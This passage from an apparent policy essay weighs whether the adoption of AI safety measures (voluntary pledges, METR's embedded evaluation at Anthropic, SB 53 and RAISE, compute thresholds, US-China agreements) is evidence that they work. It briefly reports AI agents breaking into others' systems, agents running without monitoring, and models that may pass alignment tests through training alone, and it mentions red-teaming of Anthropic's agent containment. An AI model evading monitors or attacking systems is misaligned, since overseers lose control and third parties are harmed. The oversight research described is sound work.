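Signing also offered some political relief. The meeting was meant to calm public fears about AI, and opposition to new data centres was growing in both parties. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump used the occasion to support building data centres quickly despite local objections. On the same day, the New York Times reported that staff at OpenAI, which had a published safety framework at the time, had warned about the security of its models months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and that executives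 had pressed for faster testing.

Several companies were already taking some of the steps. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR assess the risk from AI agents inside their companies, in the pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). If these four now hire outside auditors, it will be hard to tell how much the accord contributed.

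Other joint pledges followed. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, in which they promised ways to shut their systems down. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the call lacked a means of enforcement (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that signed ten "Dumfries House Principles", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). That made three joint pledges in ten weeks, a rate that is possible only if each pledge changes little about what the companies do.

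### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's follow-up to the accord is the best documented, though most of it began before the accord. Amodei promised embedded evaluators on 12 September. Six days later, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building the capacity for such work. On 15 October, Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and it linked this step to both the September promise and the accord.

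The team has six people, with company laptops, desks and internal tools. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave up the right to block what METR publishes. Anthropic can still remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

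This step exposes Anthropic to more risk than signing a pledge would, because six outsiders can now see whether it does what it claims and can report if it doesn't. A developer with a lot to hide would risk much more by taking this step than an honest one would, which is Spence's condition for an informative signal. The signal is weaker to the extent that Anthropic can end the arrangement when it likes.

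Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not effectively check Anthropic because it had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had also disclosed that some of its employees had strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it worked in a building that hosted some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR also proposed the kind of policy it is now reviewing.

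These are good reasons to discount METR's reassurances, but they make its criticisms more credible. A reviewer with friends at the company has reason to be gentle, so an unfavourable finding probably reflects what the reviewer saw. METR published both reassurances and criticisms that autumn.

### METR's October review

On 20 October METR published an assessment of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older, weaker terms. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

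Anthropic had rated this risk as low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the models probably couldn't do much harm without somebody noticing, that they probably had no serious hidden faults, and that if they did, the company's monitoring would probably catch the harmful behaviour.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some evidence that Anthropic kept out of the public version made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

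The absence of a disaster at Anthropic is poor evidence that the safeguards it adopted work, because a company with the same models and worse safeguards might well have had the same record. That record will also become less reassuring as models improve.

Anthropic's own disclosures support this. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger who read all 186 pages of the report noted that the company had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and had disclosed a gap in a classifier against chemical and biological misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The classifier was running, and outsiders could see that the company had adopted it, but it didn't do all it was supposed to.

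Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several lapses, including agents that ran without monitoring or restrictions and had access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic reported these itself, in a document it had promised to publish. The admissions are fairly convincing because they go against the company's interest, but Anthropic chose what to include, and METR's review suggests that the examples it left out were less flattering.

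Even a fully independent auditor would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its safety promises. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because companies seldom make claims about risk that are precise enough to confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on the test.

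Narrower checks are already possible. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its internal agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities.

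## Adoption by regulators and legislators

METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, but it can't order the company to fix anything, as a government can. Officials have their own reasons to favour restrictions, and many of these apply whether or not a restriction works. Even so, a government's approval of a safety rule looks more disinterested than a developer's, because the government doesn't have to pay for the fixes.

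### What officials gain and what they fear

The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials who run government agencies try to enlarge their budgets, because their pay, prestige and influence tend to grow with them. The legislature that funds an agency seldom knows what the agency's work costs, so it often pays for more work than it should. Niskanen later revised the theory, saying that officials care mostly about the money left over once the work is done. Under either version, officials have a reason to welcome new duties for their agencies.

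New York's law on frontier AI, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, gives its enforcers new powers and funding. It creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that this office can write further rules. The largest developers will pay assessments to fund the oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Someone who hoped to run the office would like the law even if it did nothing for safety. The legislators who voted for it get none of these benefits, so Niskanen's theory explains an agency's support better than a legislator's.

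Officials also care about their reputations. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of FDA drug regulation, Daniel Carpenter argued that the agency's power depends on its reputation among doctors, scientists, companies and politicians, and that it acts to protect that reputation. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept refusing to approve the sedative thalidomide without better safety data. Doctors in other countries then found that it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and Kelsey became a national hero. An agency that wants to be known for rigour has a reason to check the evidence, which makes its approval more informative.

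But the same concern can make officials too cautious. When something they allowed kills people, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but when they block something that would have saved people, hardly anybody can say who would have lived. Suppose an official cares only about blame, and gets nine times as much for allowing a disaster as for restricting something harmless. If a restriction has a 10% chance of being needed, the expected blame is 0.9 whether the official refuses it (10% of 9) or adopts it (90% of 1). The official will therefore adopt any restriction with more than a 10% chance of being needed, and outsiders learn only that the official put the chance above 10%. If both mistakes brought equal blame, they would learn that the official put it above 50%.

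This official resembles the keen adviser in Calvert's model, whose endorsements are weak evidence and whose refusals are strong.

This imbalance can change when the people harmed by delay protest. The FDA sped up some approvals after AIDS activists surrounded its headquarters in 1988 to demand faster access to experimental drugs. In AI, much of the pressure against delay comes from companies and their investors. California also has a lot to lose by driving them away, since 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, according to State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The European Union has few frontier developers, so its rules fall mostly on foreign firms. If both adopt the same restriction, California's adoption is more surprising and therefore better evidence.

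### Reasons, votes and courts

Governments also have to do several things in public that a company can do in private, and these can offset some of the bias.

Legislatures can give reasons for a law, which show what they thought they were adopting. California's SB 53 opens with findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them were reporting enough to protect the public. It cited a report by the governor's experts and testimony from its own hearings. It did not find that frameworks prevent disasters. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way to generate evidence for later policies. The passage of SB 53 is therefore some evidence that the public needed more information about AI risk, but very little evidence that frameworks reduce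 that risk.

Adoption shows more when it follows hearings and contested votes, because opponents look for flaws. An Assembly committee passed SB 53 by 10 votes to 0. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, legislators then narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents. Among other changes, they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. The opponents may have had a good argument or a lot of influence, and the analysis doesn't show which. The provisions that stayed had at least faced people who wanted to remove them.

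The size of a majority is harder to interpret. The California Senate approved the final text of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so this looks more like a party vote than a judgement on the evidence. New York's Senate passed amendments to the RAISE Act by 58 to 1 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*). That vote crossed party lines, but one would also expect near-unanimity for a bill that nobody finds very demanding.

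Courts review agency rules more closely than laws passed by legislatures. In 1981 American road-safety officials dropped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Two years later the Supreme Court sent the decision back because the agency hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags. An agency that expects this kind of review has to collect evidence and answer objections, whichever way it decides. A legislature mostly doesn't have to, because judges usually ask only whether a law has some rational basis, unless it touches something like free speech. Rules from New York's new office would have to survive a harder test than the act that created the office, but a court would be checking the office's reasoning, not whether the rules worked.

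### What officials can know

Officials mostly see what a developer chooses to give them, while the developer can run its own models, read its incident reports and ask its engineers. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

Even an outside evaluator with good access can't publish everything it sees. Anthropic let METR examine internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but a legislator who read the assessment had to take much of it on trust. SB 53 gives California a little more information, because the largest developers must write regular summaries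 of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally and send them to the state.

Officials do have the advantage that people who disagree come to them. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that a poorly informed decision-maker can reach the right decision if the parties lobbying it know the facts, can't lie outright, and want sufficiently different things. Each side then has a reason to reveal whatever the other leaves out.

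AI policy meets these conditions only in part. A start-up can tell a committee what an audit would cost it, and a civil liberties group can explain how a government might abuse a power to shut models down. Anthropic or OpenAI would be a poor source on either point. But campaigners who think a model is dangerous usually haven't seen the developer's test results, and rival developers, who could guess at the results, may prefer not to have the question raised. A government's adoption of a rule is therefore better evidence that the rule is workable for many companies than that the danger it addresses is real.

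### Laws built on company documents

The European Union, California and New York have all adopted some version of the frontier safety framework. The EU's AI Act of 2024 required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but left the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. That month, California Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, which had been a narrower bill, drawing on the work of the governor's expert group (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

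| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation that brings a model under the rules | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Framework | Write one, follow it, share it with the EU's AI Office | Write one, publish it, follow it | Write one, publish it, follow it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Depends on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
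| Enforcer | AI Office, through the AI Act | State attorney general | New state office and attorney general |

Each law's central duty is something several developers were already doing. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher attributes this to politics, because lawmakers could pass something only by working with the industry's existing approach. Whatever the reason, the laws continue the series of adoptions that began with METR's proposal.

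New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended version, described in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), closely tracks California's law. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Matching the laws is sensible because a company can then comply with both at once, but that benefit is administrative. New York's original bill reflected a more independent judgement about AI safety than the final act.

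When a state simply copies another state's measure, its adoption adds no evidence that the measure works. Suppose a state that judges for itself adopts 60% of the measures that work and 20% of those that don't, a likelihood ratio of 3. Its adoption raises the chance that a measure works from 50% to 75%. If a neighbouring state with the same record judges the measure separately and adopts it too, the ratios multiply to 9 and the estimate rises to 90%. If the neighbour simply copies, it would have adopted the measure whether or not it worked, so the estimate stays at 75%.

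Most borrowing is partial. If the neighbour copies half the time and otherwise judges for itself, it will adopt 80% of the working measures that the other state has adopted and 60% of those that don't work. Its adoption therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, which raises the combined ratio to 4 and the estimated probability that the measure works to 80%.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law. Because Newsom invited other states to copy California, the three laws probably represent rather less than three independent judgements. The differences between the laws are more informative than the similarities. For example, New York gave companies 72 hours to report an incident,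 a deadline it didn't copy from California, which gave them 15 days.

Two states that don't copy each other can still fail to be independent if both rely on the same source. Here both relied on the companies' own documents, which have turned out to be weaker than they looked. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, found it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached. Gallagher sees this as Anthropic minimising its commitments, but it may also be what any lawyer would advise once a broken promise can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Either way, the legislature required companies to have frameworks but did not require the safeguards in the best-known one.

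OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as highly capable in cybersecurity. On Gallagher's reading of OpenAI's framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. California law required OpenAI to follow its framework, but OpenAI had written the disputed sentence, and no independent body existed to interpret it before the release.

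### The compute threshold

Governments have also adopted compute thresholds, which means they regulate models whose training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as did SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and later SB 53 and RAISE. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a good argument for regulating with compute thresholds. More computation has generally meant more capable models, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. Heim and Koessler recommended using a threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and wanted regulators to update it and add other measures.

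The usual worry was that thresholds would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, also warned that regulators would have to either handle many models or raise the threshold over time.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold in California's SB 53 did not cover them. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the models used and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic's figure can fairly be compared with the threshold because SB 53 counts fine-tuning and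 reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes McCandlish's clarification that Anthropic's figure does too.

Anthropic said only that "most" of its models fall below the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, pointed out that its largest models may still exceed it. If one does, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 and needs a framework. But the framework has to cover only its frontier models, and only those models require a published risk summary at release. The law therefore required neither for most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, a voluntary practice of the kind SB 53 was meant to make dependable.

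A threshold can go out of date quickly because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability. If, for illustration, they cut it to a third each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. A threshold can also miss efficient developers while catching inefficient ones, so the forecasters may also be right. According to JD Supra, New York's original bill tried to close one gap by covering cheaper models trained on the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation. The final act uses California's definition, which has no such provision.

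McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for leaving the July break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state had said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. But a lower compute threshold might not have made the incident reportable, because the law counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. An incident can also qualify under one of the law's other definitions, but those are narrow too.

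Four governments had used compute thresholds by the end of 2025, which was good evidence that such thresholds are feasible. Operations are simple to count, and a company can tell in advance whether a rule will apply to it. Adoption was poor evidence that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would identify the dangerous models, because the officials who chose it had no way to check. When President Biden signed his executive order, no publicly known model had used that much computation, and developers kept their later figures secret. Later American rules reused the number, though nobody had learned much more about it.

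When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same compute threshold. It would be a mistake to read his signature as an endorsement of that threshold, because his veto message is better evidence of his views.

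California's legislators expected SB 53's definition of a frontier model to become outdated. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change it. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, and McCandlish says this would affect Anthropic more than most developers because it trains models more efficiently. That disclosure deserves some weight as a statement against interest because it gave competitors useful information and invited stricter rules for Anthropic's own models, although it also advertised the company's efficiency.

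Developers are already proposing other measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to a suggestion from OpenAI's chief scientist that developers set limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures but listed three drawbacks. One is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. If a legislature adopts a loss limit next year, its vote will be weak evidence about whether these drawbacks matter. Comparing models' loss with what they can do would provide much stronger evidence.

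### Two leaders who changed course

A government's adoption of a safety proposal should be most informative when it contradicts what its leader has said before, as Nixon's opening to China did. President Trump and Governor Newsom both seemed to provide examples in the autumn of 2026.

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

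If the evidence had persuaded Trump that AI could be catastrophic, one would expect him to accept some rule that the companies disliked, and to keep to it after the congressional elections on 3 November. If he was worried about votes, he would sound more concerned before the elections than after them. If he was worried about hacking and China, he would put intelligence officials in charge and leave the companies' conduct mostly to them.

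The record fits the security explanation best. An intelligence chief runs the task force, the White House accord of 29 September was voluntary, and Trump made his support for guardrails conditional on the race with China. The electoral explanation fits the November speech, but it fits the guardrails remark less well, since that came at about the time of the vote. The persuasion explanation fits worst, though Trump may have been persuaded of something milder than catastrophe.

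The task force alone would have misled people about whether the president was persuaded of catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a persuaded president would set up such a task force 60% of the time and an unpersuaded one 40% of the time. If the chance that he is persuaded starts at 50%, the announcement raises it to 60%. Suppose also that a persuaded president would publicly reject robust regulation 30% of the time and an unpersuaded one 60% of the time. The November speech then lowers the chance to about 43%, below the original 50%.

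Adoption for security reasons can still be evidence about some risks. Intelligence officials may know unpublished things about AI-assisted hacking, and if their advice led to the task force, its creation is modest evidence that the hacking threat is serious. The task force's creation has little bearing on whether AI could destroy humanity, the claim Trump had called a hoax.

After a summer of incidents with AI agents, Newsom went further and ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. That September he also signed laws on independent safety reviewers and AI auditors. The resulting proposals appeared in November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*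 (2026). Under these proposals, the state would set minimum standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to build its own successors.

These proposals are better evidence than the task force that Newsom changed his mind, because they would burden companies that California depends on and he had previously rejected a shutdown requirement and outside audits. But he also had political reasons to make them. The announcement attacked Trump for leaving regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse", although SB 53, which Newsom had signed fourteen months earlier, also lets companies write their own standards. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to enforce whatever the legislature passes and take the blame if a large developer moves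 away.

Trump and Newsom both changed course in response to the same few months of AI agents breaking into other people's systems, so their decisions were not independent.

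## Adoption by rival states and by critics

Governments that distrust each other seem to be more independent judges than Trump and Newsom. If the United States proposes a limit on weapons, Russia or China will suspect a trick and have its own experts check the terms. Their interests also conflict, so each side should normally refuse to sign a rule that quietly favors the other. An idea that both sides accept has therefore passed review by people who wanted to find flaws in it.

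Rivals sometimes sign agreements for reasons that have little to do with whether the idea is right. The rule may forbid something neither side wants to do, or it may favour one side while the other signs in exchange for something else. One side may also plan to cheat, and want the agreement because it restrains the other.

| Why both signed | Before signing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both think the rule protects them | At least one is preparing to do what the rule forbids | Both stop |
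| Neither wants to do the forbidden thing | Neither has plans to do it | Nothing changes |
| The rule favours one side | That side pushes for the terms that help it | It leaves when the terms stop helping |
| One side plans to cheat | It resists inspections | It carries on in secret |

### Missile defence

In the 1960s American strategists concluded that anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads, would make both superpowers less safe. If one could protect its cities, the other would build more missiles to get past the defences, and in a crisis each would have more reason to fire first.

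Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, rejected this argument in London in February 1967. According to notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy", and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He told the British he fully understood how one side's defences could prompt the other to build up its offensive weapons, but he thought that if every country perfected its defences, mankind could live in peace.

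That June, Kosygin met President Johnson at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records that Kosygin told Johnson in the morning that offensive weapons caused far more tension than ABMs did. Over lunch, US defence secretary Robert McNamara urged Kosygin to accept limits on both kinds of weapon. Kosygin objected to limiting ABMs alone, but said he would agree if the two countries considered offensive and defensive weapons together. Yet in May 1972 the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each side two defensive bases, later cut to one.

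Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, attributed the change to the spread of an idea. American experts worked out the theory of arms control, the US government adopted it as its negotiating position, and the experts passed it on to the Soviet Union. They had opportunities to do so at an international conference in India in 1964, where two American scientists gave a paper on missile defence, and in a group of American and Soviet specialists that met for ten years from 1965. The agenda for one joint meeting includes a Soviet proposal to discuss reducing ABM systems and "keeping them thin", according to a document from the National Security Archive.

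The Soviet conversion was less dramatic than Kosygin's outbursts suggest. Timerbaev (2023) recalls in *On Libya, Antimissile Defense, as Well as Other Autobiographical Events* that in March 1966 Moscow told its ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to sound out the Americans about limiting ABMs as part of a package with offensive weapons. The American who heard the offer was unenthusiastic. Soviet leaders continued to oppose ABM limits in public, including at Glassboro. Dobrynin later told an American official that his government had debated the issue at length, and that it was a mistake to have McNamara make his presentation in front of so many people. Kosygin's rejection in 1967 is therefore poor evidence of what the Soviet government thought, which makes its signature in 1972 weaker evidence that the argument changed its mind.

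*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives a rival account, which explains the treaty by bargaining. In this account, President Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics would produce a far better ABM system than the Soviets could build. They wanted twelve bases. In August 1969 the Senate approved the first two, and only because the vice president broke a tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress wouldn't pay for the rest, and began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same low number. When Congress seemed willing to pay for more, they changed their minds again and asked for four American bases to one Soviet base.

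Laird and Packard's side would not have changed position with the mood of the Senate if they had thought that missile defences were dangerous in themselves. Officials at the State Department and the arms control agency did think so, and they pressed for a ban throughout. American officials therefore held two incompatible opinions of missile defences when the United States signed the treaty. Laird and Packard's side also won a clause that let either country withdraw, and in 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice under it so that the United States could build new defences.

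The Soviets also had bargaining motives. Adler lists several in a note, including the American lead in technology, a wish to lock in parity between the two countries, and saving money. A country that expects to lose an arms race has a good reason to end it, regardless of its views on stability.

The two accounts are compatible. The spread of the idea helps explain why the superpowers came to treat defences as something to limit, which had struck Kosygin as perverse. Bargaining helps explain when they signed and on what terms. The treaty is good evidence that neither government thought an ABM race was worthwhile in 1972, but only modest evidence that missile defences destabilise. If Adler is right, the Soviets accepted the argument after hearing it from Americans, so their agreement is more like approval from a hostile referee than independent confirmation.

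### A ban that one side ignored

A month before the ABM Treaty, the same two governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union was one of three countries that looked after the convention's official documents. Within about two years it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that expanded its secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

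The United States did not sacrifice much by signing either. Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because they added little to the power of a country with nuclear weapons, while a poorer enemy might find them a cheap substitute. The Soviet Union gave up nothing by signing, its military evidently valued the weapons, and a ban on its rival's made its own more valuable. The two enemies' agreement in 1972 therefore did not mean that both considered these weapons useless.

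The ban could not stop a determined cheat because it had no inspection system, but this doesn't show that it was a bad idea. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's renunciation, so some of them may have thought they were only keeping up with the United States.

Missile defences were much easier to watch, because they needed enormous radars that satellites could photograph. The Soviets cheated on the ABM Treaty as well, by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, but American intelligence spotted it in 1983 and Moscow eventually admitted the violation. A signature is better evidence when the adversary expects to be caught cheating. A limit on the largest AI data centres might resemble the ABM Treaty, since they are also hard to hide. A rule about what military software may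 decide is closer to the germ weapons ban, because violations are harder to see.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). It was the first time the two countries had said this together.

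Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the Lima statement a place to start and said he didn't believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The United States had gone further in 2022, when it promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision on using nuclear weapons. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so a country could comply and still let an AI system warn its leader of incoming missiles.

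The Lima agreement took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, even though it seems to rule out something neither side wanted to do. Two months before Lima, China had declined to sign a non-binding declaration with a similar passage at a summit in Seoul, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. China's view of the danger can hardly have changed in that time. It may have disliked other parts of the Seoul text, or preferred to make the promise directly to the American president. Either way, its agreement depended on more than whether the principle was right.

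The September 2026 summit in Washington produced more practical results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel in writing, although ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) noted that the Chinese statement gave few details.

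A channel restricts nobody, so neither government sacrifices anything by agreeing to one. The agreement does suggest that both can imagine one of them mistaking an AI incident for an attack by the other, which is believable after a summer of AI agents breaking into other people's computers. The channel will work only if somebody answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

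The agreement with the widest scope is also the weakest of these. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's account included a line that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but that phrase is very vague.

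Without a text, even the American version of the agreement is unclear. In the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally of not launching a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first wording might stop a drone from choosing its own target, but the last would hardly restrict any army, since none plans to let software start an invasion on its own.

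China has used definitions in a similar way. Breaking Defense reported that China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off. China can therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons that leaves out nearly all the ones a military might want to build.

Both governments have been more cautious when asked to sign a document. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, earlier in 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but the United States and China did not. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily. Jin thought that China was catching up and wanted to keep its freedom to develop military AI, while the United States wanted to protect its lead. Jin also thought that each feared the other would cheat,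 because military AI is secret and hard to inspect. If Jin is right, these governments will mostly sign agreements that don't restrict their plans.

### Chip controls, which only one side wants

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Because the United States is also the beneficiary, its adoption of the controls shows little beyond its belief that they would help it. Supporters sometimes cite China's opposition instead, reasoning that Beijing would complain only if the policy harmed it.

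Beijing complains about the controls, and Xi raised them with Biden in Lima, which Sullivan said was not surprising. But complaining takes little effort, and a government might object even to a useless restriction because it is insulting or because removing it would be a diplomatic win. Suppose, with invented figures, that China would protest 95% of the time if the controls were slowing its AI companies and 80% of the time if they weren't. A protest would then raise the probability that the controls work from 50% to only 54%.

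Chinese companies' spending is more informative. Some have rented computing power in overseas data centres that hold chips they couldn't import, which they would have less reason to do if domestic chips were as good. If they would do this 80% of the time when foreign chips mattered to them and 40% of the time otherwise, the chance that the chips matter rises from 50% to 67%. The rentals also show that companies could get around the export controls. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this kind of access as well. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double if it lost that access entirely.

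Companies' own statements also support this. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told an interviewer that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The admission was awkward for a founder, although it also made the company's results look more impressive.

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the restricted chips, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia had lost much of its Chinese market because of them and that they had encouraged Chinese competitors. Nvidia had an obvious reason to say this, but its lost sales were real. Its opposition is good evidence that the controls hurt Nvidia, but little evidence of whether they slow Chinese AI. If Chinese buyers could replace every Nvidia chip with an equally good domestic one, Nvidia would lose the whole Chinese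 market without any harm to China's AI companies.

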